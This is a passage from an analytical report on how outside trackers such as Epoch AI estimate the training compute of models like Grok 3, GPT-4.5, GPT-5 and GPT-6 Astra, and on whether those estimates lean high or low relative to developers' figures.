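Forum commenters have argued for about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One pointed out that Musk's 15 could refer to the number of chips, because he was also discussing Grok 2's cluster, while a member of xAI's team had said ten. The commenter also argued from the dates that the model got most of its compute from xAI's first 100,000 H100s. Those were running in early September 2024, and the next 100,000 chips took another 92 days to install, so the second batch could not have started before December. Pre-training was over by January. At 40% utilization, the first 100,000 chips would have needed about three months to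 reach 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The same dates don't rule out Epoch AI's figure. If the first 100,000 chips ran from the start of September to the end of December, they could have reached 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 44% utilization with 16-bit numbers. But that run would have used 293 million GPU-hours, about 50% more than the 200 million R&D World reported. To reach the same total in 200 million GPU-hours, the chips would have needed either 65% utilization with 16-bit numbers, far more than Meta or Nvidia achieved, or 32% utilization with 8-bit numbers. The number format could therefore account for the entire disagreement, and xAI's public statements don't settle it.

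Epoch AI's list still gives 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, about 1.5 times the commenters' figure. Both figures are well above the 10²⁶ threshold in the American laws, so choosing one over the other doesn't change Grok 3's position under them.

The Grok 3 figure affects the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. A separate Epoch AI summary puts Grok 4's training compute at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only 9% more than Grok 3's. If Grok 3 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same 9% increase would put Grok 4 at about 3.3 × 10²⁶.

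How much training compute xAI added for Grok 4 is also uncertain. The opening slide of its Grok 4 presentation showed equal pre-training compute for Grok 3 and Grok 4, and xAI charges the same price for both, so Grok 4 may be the Grok 3 base model with more reinforcement learning. If so, and if Grok 3 took 200 million GPU-hours, Epoch AI's total of 246 million leaves 46 million for the additional training. If reinforcement learning instead took as many GPU-hours as pre-training, the total would be 400 million. Epoch AI calculated its estimate of the electricity for Grok 4's training, 310 gigawatt-hours, from the chip-hours, so that estimate would rise to about 500.

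### "40% of the compute of GPT-4"

For Inflection-2.5, the arithmetic takes one line:

0.4 × 2.1 × 10²⁵ = 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI instead recorded 1.0 × 10²⁵ for Inflection-2.5. Inflection AI had reported that much for the model's predecessor, Inflection-2, and Inflection-2.5 did better on a range of benchmarks, so Epoch AI's staff assumed that it had used at least as much compute. The adjustment raises the figure by only a factor of 1.2, but it moves the model from below the European threshold to exactly on it.

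Epoch AI's assumption that Inflection AI didn't build a better model with less compute is weak. Inflection AI released the two models less than four months apart. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues found, a developer could match a model's performance after that time with about 60% of the compute. Epoch AI itself later argued that GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less compute.

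Inflection AI must also have based its 40% figure on an outside estimate, a leak or private information about GPT-4. Inflection-2.5 would reach 10²⁵ FLOP only if GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵. Assuming log-normal errors, Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-4 implies a probability of about one in three that it did.

Claude 3 Opus allows only a looser comparison. Epoch AI describes its training compute as known to be similar to GPT-4's, which would allow a difference in either direction. Epoch AI's imputed value of 1.6 × 10²⁵ is 0.76 times the GPT-4 estimate.

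### GPT-4.5: two incompatible estimates

When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it published neither the model's size nor its training compute. Epoch AI lists 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which its staff inferred from benchmark scores. That is three times the estimate for GPT-4.

OpenAI's own remarks suggest a larger increase in compute. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* quotes the company's statement that "with every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities", and concludes that GPT-4.5 may have used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o. The model's name also suggests a tenfold increase, though over GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had historically increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole number, so the half step from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be a factor of about 10. Ten times GPT-4's compute is 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and ten times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4o is 3.8 ×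 10²⁶ FLOP.

A statement from inside the project is also consistent with a large training run. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the necessary compute "was not available as part of one cluster", so the company trained the model across several. Tootoonchian didn't give the size of any cluster. Lockwood also thinks the model's price reflects its size, since OpenAI charged 10 to 15 times as much per token as for GPT-4o. Price is a poorer guide, because it includes a profit margin and depends on the chips used to run the model.

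Epoch AI made the best hardware estimate when it worked out what OpenAI had spent on compute in 2024. It used a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and a run of 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September. Each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The geometric means are about 63,000 chips and 122 days:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours ≈ 185 million H100-hours

185 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

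This is 12 times the GPT-4 estimate, or nine times if utilization was 30%. If the errors in the two ranges are independent, combining them gives an 80% interval of about 1.5 to 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even with the smallest cluster and the shortest run, the chips would have had to average just 21% of peak speed for the total to be as low as 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The cost estimates also conflict with the lower figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, which it estimated cost around $500 million. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a run of the lower size would have cost about $63 million. Epoch AI's rough figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training would pay for about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilization, which is less than the hardware estimate but still more than twice the figure on the list.

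Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP still gives the older, imputed value of 6.4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.5. For its later work on OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used the hardware inputs, explaining that it had more evidence about the cluster and the training duration than about FLOP. The hardware estimate deserves more weight because several kinds of evidence support it.

The imputed figure is therefore probably about 25% to 30% of the true value. Improving efficiency should have made it too high, but GPT-4.5 scored worse than its compute would predict. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a much smaller model.

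### GPT-5: a ranking without a total

Outsiders have almost no statements about the compute used for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Epoch AI ranked its training compute below GPT-4.5's but gave no FLOP total. That puts GPT-5 below roughly 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP using the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5, or below 6.4 × 10²⁵ using the figure on the list, so even the upper limit is uncertain by a factor of four.

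A rough total needs assumptions about the base model and about post-training. Epoch AI used a range of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and assumed that turning it into reasoning models such as o1 and the December 2024 preview of o3 added between 1% and 30%. If GPT-5 started from a base model of about GPT-4o's scale, the totals would be:

| Post-training as a share of pre-training | Total for GPT-5 (FLOP) |
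|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0–5.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 30% | 1.3–6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 100% | 2–10 × 10²⁵ |

The share had probably risen by then. At the tenfold growth every four months that Epoch AI cites, post-training compute would have grown 100-fold in the eight months between the o3 preview and GPT-5. It would have caught up with pre-training compute if it started at 1% of it, as in the last row, and reached 30 times pre-training compute if it started at 30%. The total in the second case would be at least 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the central estimate for GPT-4.5. If Epoch AI's ranking is right, post-training either started near the bottom of the range or grew more slowly. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiments and data to scale it further.

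The total also depends on how much text OpenAI used. One forum commenter imagined a GPT-5 with 250 billion active parameters, trained on about 300 trillion tokens and then given as much GPU time for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Pre-training alone would take 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the whole run could cost about $1 billion. The commenter called that many tokens unlikely, but the example shows that a small model that is cheap to run can take more compute to train than a large one.

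OpenAI's stock of chips sets an upper limit on the compute of a training run. Transformer reports You's figure of about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and cites an estimate that serving users took up 44% of the company's compute. If OpenAI had put all the remaining chips into one run for 90 days, at the H100's speed and 40% utilization, the run would have used about 8.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI would also have had to stop all its experiments, so the real limit was much lower.

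### The leading models of 2026

OpenAI has disclosed more about the hardware for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, than it did for GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company described the model's training as its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas. The documents released with the model don't add to this. The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but gives no figure for compute, parameters or tokens.

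Accounts of the number of chips also conflict. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes a post by Nvidia's chief executive that refers to "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", which the article's text takes to mean 100,000 server racks. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, so that would be 7.2 million chips. At about 140 kilowatts each, the racks would draw 14 gigawatts, more than seven times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, referred to "more than 100,000 GPUs", which is about 1,400 racks.

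A FLOP estimate also needs the length of the run. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives 90 to 120 days and a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Infobae calculated the cost from the number of chips, the days and a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per GPU-hour, so it isn't separate evidence. *GPT 6*, a web page that collects news about the model, suggests that the run may have been longer. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying on 12 March 2026 that the company was "training right now" in Abilene, the site of Stargate. OpenAI released the model 175 days later.

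A Blackwell chip can do about 2,500 teraFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 2.5 times as much as an H100. For 100,000 chips, the results are:

| Length of run | Utilization | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 30% | 5.8 × 10²⁶ |
| 105 days | 40% | 9.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 120 days | 50% | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 175 days | 40% | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |

With 8-bit numbers, the totals could be up to twice as high. They would be lower if OpenAI increased the number of chips in stages, as Nvidia did for Nemotron-4, or if 100,000 was only the peak. Axios also reported that OpenAI used other models in a significant role to supervise Astra's training, and the company hasn't said whether the 100,000 GPUs include the ones that ran them.

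Despite this uncertainty, GPT-6 Astra is almost certainly above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, because 100,000 Blackwell chips at 30% utilization would pass it in just over two weeks. Epoch AI's September 2025 forecast that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5 also appears to have been right, since OpenAI described the run as its largest ever. You's expectation that no new run of 10²⁷ FLOP would come before 2027 is harder to judge, because that figure falls inside the range.

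The middle estimate for GPT-6, 9.1 × 10²⁶, is 1.8 times the 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which Epoch AI's summary of its findings still lists as the largest known training run. It is only about 43 times the estimate for GPT-4. Under OpenAI's old pattern of a 100-fold increase for each whole number, GPT-6 would have taken 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, so a model's name has become a poor guide to its scale.

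A model's price is also a poor guide to its training compute. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, compared with $75 for GPT-4.5. If the hardware estimates are right, GPT-6 Astra took more than three times as much compute to train as GPT-4.5, yet its price was less than a seventh as high.

The developers of Claude Fable 5, Gemini 4 and the successors to Grok 4 appear to have made no comparable public statements about training. Their total computing power doesn't show how much they used to train a particular model. For example, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so even a $1 billion training run would be only 2% of that. The totals are even harder to interpret for Grok, because xAI is now part of SpaceX, which rents some of its data centre capacity to other companies, including Anthropic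 and Google.

Benchmark scores can't replace the missing statements either. Epoch AI doesn't apply its method to reasoning models, and scores are now too close together to distinguish one amount of compute from another. In the results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, six models from three developers scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a gap of about seven questions out of 198. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of smaller models, scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1.

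## Do the differences lean in one direction?

Outside estimates average about 1.35 times the comparison figure in the 18 pairs where the two figures are based on separate evidence. Much of that excess depends on the assumption that chips reach 40% of their peak speed over a training run. Assuming 30% instead lowers the average to 1.15, an excess that could easily be due to chance. All 18 pairs concern models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, so they provide little evidence about OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

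### What would count as a bias

Single estimates miss in both directions. A bias is a lean that remains after averaging, and the geometric mean of the signed ratios measures it. For n ratios r₁ to rₙ:

G = exp((ln r₁ + … + ln rₙ) ÷ n)

Even without bias, chance will move G away from 1 in a small sample, so the test for bias is whether a 90% interval around G excludes 1. The interval narrows as the number of pairs grows.

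The ratios must also come from pairs whose two figures could have differed. Adding pairs whose figures share a token count pulls G towards 1 and makes the interval too narrow.

### Twenty-nine pairs

The table lists the pairs of figures from the earlier sections. Independence is "none" where both figures depend on the same token count. It is "partial" where the two figures share a source or the comparison figure is partly an outside estimate. "Separate" pairs compare chip-hours or test scores with a count of operations. The chip-hours rows show what a tracker would have estimated assuming 40% utilization and 16-bit speed.

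| Model | Basis of the outside estimate | Comparison figure | Signed ratio | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | parameters and tokens | developer's total | 1.00 | none |
| Gopher | parameters and tokens | developer's total | 0.80 | none |
| PaLM | parameters and tokens | developer's total | 1.00 | none |
| Llama 3.1 405B | parameters and tokens | developer's total | 1.00 | none |
| Nemotron-4 340B | chips and published utilization | operation count | 1.04 | none |
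| GPT-4 | chips and time | leaked total | 0.98 | partial |
| Claude 3 Opus | test scores | GPT-4 estimate | 0.76 | partial |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | test scores | remark about cost | 1.3 | partial |
| Inflection-2.5 | predecessor's total | 40% of GPT-4 estimate | 1.2 | partial |
| Grok-3 | chips, time and xAI's remarks | ten times Grok-2 estimate | 1.5 | partial |
| GPT-4.5 | test scores | hardware estimate | 0.25 | partial |
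| Llama 2 7B | chip-hours | operation count | 0.99 | separate |
| Llama 2 13B | chip-hours | operation count | 1.06 | separate |
| Llama 2 34B | chip-hours | operation count | 1.14 | separate |
| Llama 2 70B | chip-hours | operation count | 0.92 | separate |
| Llama 3 8B | chip-hours | operation count | 2.57 | separate |
| Llama 3 70B | chip-hours | operation count | 1.45 | separate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | chip-hours | operation count | 1.16 | separate |
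| Llama 4 Scout | chip-hours | operation count | 1.75 | separate |
| Llama 4 Maverick | chip-hours | operation count | 1.51 | separate |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chip-hours | operation count | 1.15 | separate |
| DeepSeek-V2 | test scores | operation count | 4.6 | separate |
| Qwen-2 | test scores | operation count | 1.1 | separate |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | test scores | operation count | 1.9 | separate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | test scores | developer's total | 0.68 | separate |
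| Llama 3 8B | test scores, Llama 3 family removed | operation count | 0.49 | separate |
| Llama 3 70B | test scores, Llama 3 family removed | operation count | 3.2 | separate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | test scores, Llama 3 family removed | developer's total | 1.2 | separate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | SemiAnalysis chart from before the release | developer's total | 1.3 | separate |

This comparison excludes Inflection-2 because its ratio is 1 by construction, PaLM 2 because its only estimate reuses the leaked numbers, and Gemini 1.0 Ultra because Google has not disclosed a total and none has leaked.

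In the summary below, the spread is the factor within which about two thirds of the ratios lie on either side of the mean.

| Pairs | Number | Geometric mean | 90% interval | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | 1.17 | 0.98–1.38 | 1.7 |
| No independence | 5 | 0.96 | 0.87–1.07 | 1.1 |
| Partial | 6 | 0.87 | 0.51–1.49 | 1.9 |
| Separate | 18 | 1.35 | 1.09–1.68 | 1.7 |
| Separate, with 30% utilization | 18 | 1.15 | 0.92–1.45 | 1.8 |

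At 40% utilization, the separate pairs meet the test for a bias because the interval excludes 1, but at 30% they don't. A single model has a large effect here too, since the mean at 30% would be 1.06 without DeepSeek-V2.

The sample is also effectively smaller than 18, because the pairs cover only 13 models and Llama 3.1 405B appears four times. Counting each model once still gives a lean of 1.40 at 40% utilization and 1.17 at 30%, so the repeats don't create it. But nine of the 13 models are Meta's, so a Meta reporting practice, such as counting idle chip time as training time, would affect many pairs. With a spread of 1.7, it would take more than 50 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lean of 1.2.

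The partial pairs point slightly the other way, and GPT-4.5 is the reason. Without it their mean is 1.12.

### How many fall inside the rated band?

Under Epoch AI's documented rules, an estimate from known chips and hours is Confident if staff have to guess only the utilization, so it should be within a factor of 3. All ten chip-hours pairs fall within that factor. Epoch AI calls estimates from test scores "fairly speculative", and all seven of those are well within the factor of 31 for Speculative estimates. The SemiAnalysis chart has no rating, so it is not counted here. If each estimate independently had a 90% chance of falling within its band, all 17 would do so 17% of the time.

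An error range of a factor of 3 would have covered 16 of the 18 separate pairs and 26 of all 29. The three exceptions are DeepSeek-V2, one of the two Llama 3 70B rows, and GPT-4.5, all estimated from test scores. The Speculative band looks much too wide for estimates based on test scores, at least for models from the same few months as those used to fit the curves.

### Estimates made before the answer came out

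In nearly all the separate pairs, the outside estimate was made after the developer's figure was public. In three cases the outsider made an estimate first, and all three were higher than the developer's figure. SemiAnalysis's chart put Llama 3.1 405B at 1.3 times Meta's total. Epoch AI's guess for the cost of training DeepSeek's R1 on top of its base model was 3.4 times what DeepSeek later reported. Strubell and her co-authors overestimated the computing work of Google's architecture search by a factor of 18.7. Only the Llama estimate is in the table, because the R1 figures are in dollars and the search wasn't a training run for one model.

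All three estimates were too high, but three estimates that were each equally likely to be too high or too low would all err in the same direction a quarter of the time. People are also more likely to write about a large error than about an accurate estimate.

No published study appears to measure how far, or in which direction, a tracker's estimates differ from totals that developers released later. The nearest is the comparison by Morand and colleagues, who had both chip-hours and a compute figure for 119 models in Epoch AI's database. For each model, they divided the chip-hours that the compute would need at peak speed by the chip-hours reported. They set aside 19 models where this ratio was above 100% or below 10%. For the other 100, compute rose in proportion to chip-hours, with a slope of 1.00 on a logarithmic scale and a standard error of 0.01, so the ratio for a model a thousand times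 larger would differ by at most about 15%.

That is good evidence that the relation between the two quantities doesn't change with size. It is weaker evidence that the figures are accurate, because some of the compute figures were derived from chip-hours, and excluding the 19 worst disagreements makes the rest agree more closely. Most of the 19 don't seem to be ordinary mistakes. Many were fine-tuned models, for which the database counts the base model's compute while the developer reported only the chip time for fine-tuning.

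### What pushes estimates up

**Utilization.** The ten chip-hours pairs would have an average ratio of 1 if the chips had run at 31% of peak speed. The corresponding figure for Morand and colleagues' 100 models is 27%. Epoch AI's staff would normally choose a value between 30% and 50%, the range it regards as typical, so the first figure is near the bottom of that range and the second is below it.

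Part of the gap arises because a developer's chip-hours can include interruptions that its published utilization leaves out, as Meta's seem to for Llama 3.1 405B. Multiplying the two then overestimates compute. At 50% utilization, the hardware-based estimates in the ten pairs would average 1.6 times the operation counts.

**Number format.** A tracker that uses the 8-bit peak speed with a utilization suited to 16-bit numbers doubles its estimate for an H100.

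**Better training methods.** Estimates from test scores run high for models newer than the ones that define the curve, and low for older ones.

### What pushes estimates down

The other mechanisms concern compute that trackers leave out. In its 2022 guide to estimation, Epoch AI recommended counting pre-training and fine-tuning but not the earlier versions that researchers train while looking for a good design, partly because developers seldom report that compute. Today, developers also seldom report the compute used for failed runs or, for closed models, most reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also leaves out the compute a larger model uses to generate training data for a smaller one.

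Outsiders who compare many models run into this constantly. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, plots its training compute next to that of rival models, using six operations per parameter per token. The figure for Limite 1B includes pre-training, fine-tuning and distillation but not reinforcement learning. For the rivals, the stages depend on what their developers published:

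- VibeThinker 3B has only one training stage counted, for code.
- MiniCPM5 2B has only the last trillion tokens before fine-tuning, without the pre-training that came earlier.
- Qwen3.5 has an assumed 36 trillion tokens, which is the number Alibaba reported for the previous generation.

The first two figures are too low for the models' whole training, and nobody outside Alibaba can tell which way the third is wrong.

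The table of 29 pairs can show a lean caused by utilization or test scores, but not one caused by scope. If the estimate and the comparison figure both leave out reinforcement learning, their ratio is 1 even when half the compute is missing. This limitation hardly matters for most models up to 2024. For a reasoning model that used as much compute in post-training as in pre-training, leaving out the post-training would more than cancel the upward lean in the separate pairs.

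### Reasons to state a high or low figure

Developers have motives to report both low and high figures. A low figure makes a company look efficient and can keep a model under a legal threshold. A high one can impress investors, customers and recruits, and suggest that rivals will struggle to catch up. The rules leave some room for choice, since developers often have to estimate part of their own total, such as the compute behind a model they rented from someone else. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would allow such estimates but suggests that regulators require developers to document their method, which would make the count harder to game. Motives alone don't show that developers skew their figures, and the best-known accusation, that DeepSeek understated its chip time for V3, didn't hold up when checked against its token count.

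### The models that can be checked

The pairs with separate evidence all come from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which published enough information to make them. These companies differ from the makers of closed models in ways that could affect the errors.

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, counted how many of 62 systems have a compute estimate. The systems were chosen for their importance and for an analysis of compute and capability, so the sample isn't a census. All 35 models with downloadable weights had an estimate. Of the 27 closed models, 19 had none, including every one released in 2026. Costa concludes that the missing estimates are "unlikely to be ignorable", because a developer's openness and the release date both affect whether a figure exists.

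His sample also has little evidence linking compute to models' ability to complete long tasks. Only seven of the 62 systems have both a compute figure and a time horizon from METR, an evaluator that estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time. METR's results in the sample cover only closed systems, whose compute figures are the hardest to check.

The models that can be checked are also smaller. The largest in the separate pairs is Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3 is 12 times that. Errors might grow with size if bigger clusters break down more often or if their operators use newer number formats. Morand and colleagues' slope of 1.00 is some evidence against this, but few of their models can have been close to that large.

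The estimation method also differs between open and closed models. Epoch AI can count operations for most open models but few closed ones, so an error rate measured on those counts can't be applied to GPT-4o. The seven test-score pairs are the closest substitute, because they apply the method used for closed models to open ones. But if closed developers trained more efficiently than open ones of the same date, estimates for closed models would be too high by a factor of more than 1.4.

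The sample is also unbalanced by country. Four of the 13 models in the separate pairs are Chinese, whereas the best-known closed models are mostly American. Epoch AI has specifically looked for Chinese models but says its coverage of them may still be worse. Smaller models are missing because, as Epoch AI notes, they are less likely to meet its notability criteria or have public documentation. Their absence affects counts of models above a threshold more than the accuracy of any one figure.

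### What a bias does to a trend

Many readers use training compute to see how fast it is growing, and a bias can be harmless for that purpose. Suppose true compute starts at C₀ and grows by a factor g each year. If estimates E are always too high by the same factor b, or too high by a factor that itself changes by d each year, then:

constant bias: E(t) = b × C₀ × gᵗ, so E(t + 1) ÷ E(t) = g

drifting bias: E(t) = b × dᵗ × C₀ × gᵗ, so E(t + 1) ÷ E(t) = d × g

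In the first line, b cancels out, so estimates that are all 1.4 times too high still give the right growth rate. But with compute growing 4.17-fold a year, they would make models seem to reach any given level about three months early.

A drift can come from changes in how trackers get their numbers, even if no single method gets worse. If every 2020 figure were an unbiased published total, and every 2025 figure were an estimate from test scores that was 1.4 times the true value, d would be 1.07, and a recorded growth rate of 4.17 would correspond to a true rate of 3.9.

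The most-cited early study of the trend didn't allow for errors that drift in one direction over time. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. To account for errors, they multiplied each estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 and refitted the trend, repeating this 1,000 times. They chose a factor of 2 because the two estimation methods had differed by about that much on a few papers. This widens the uncertainty around the growth rate, but errors that are equally likely to be high or low in every year don't push the rate up or down overall. They also warned that their dataset was biased in several ways and probably contained mistakes.

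In a later, better check, Epoch AI separately calculated the yearly growth of three quantities for the models with the most training compute: chip speed (1.41-fold), number of chips (1.69-fold) and length of the training run (1.53-fold). For models with all three figures, it also multiplied them together and fitted a trend to the products, which grew 4.27-fold a year, compared with 4.17-fold for recorded compute. If errors in the recorded figures had been drifting quickly, the two rates should have differed more.

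The check would have had difficulty detecting a drift of 10% a year, which compounds to a factor of 1.6 over five years, because the 90% interval for the difference between the two rates runs from −0.4 to 0.7. It is also weaker for models whose recorded compute was calculated from chips and time, because the two series agree by construction for those models.

Utilization is the most likely source of a drift, but the evidence on it conflicts. Epoch AI found, from only 22 models, that utilization rose about 1.1-fold a year. If trackers kept assuming the same utilization, their hardware estimates would fall behind by that factor each year, and recorded compute growth of 4.17-fold a year would mean true growth of 4.6-fold. The chip-hours pairs suggest the reverse. Their ratio averages 1.02 for the four Llama 2 models, from 2023, and 1.5 for the six later models, which means that the later chips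 did less useful work per hour than a tracker would assume. Six models from two companies are too few to show which trend is right. Two of those six have very low utilization because they are mixture-of-experts models, and such designs have become more common.

Estimates from test scores have had little effect on trends so far. Epoch AI inferred 11 such figures for its January 2025 comparison of Chinese and other language models, and adding them "did not noticeably change the bottom-line results". They had limited influence because the final comparison used 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Since late 2021, training compute had grown 2.9-fold a year for the Chinese models and 4.8-fold for the others. A slightly different rule for fitting the trend lines would have given 3.5 and 4.3, a bigger change than the 11 estimates made.

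If the compute estimates are biased for only Chinese models or only other countries' models, the gap between the two groups is affected more than either group's growth rate. Epoch AI estimated that the Chinese trend was about two years behind. If the estimates for the other countries' leading models were all 1.4 times too high, and the Chinese figures were right, the gap would shrink by about four months.

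Missing figures may now be a bigger problem than wrong ones. If the largest closed models of 2026 have no compute estimate, a trend fitted to the other models will flatten even if the leading developers keep training larger models.
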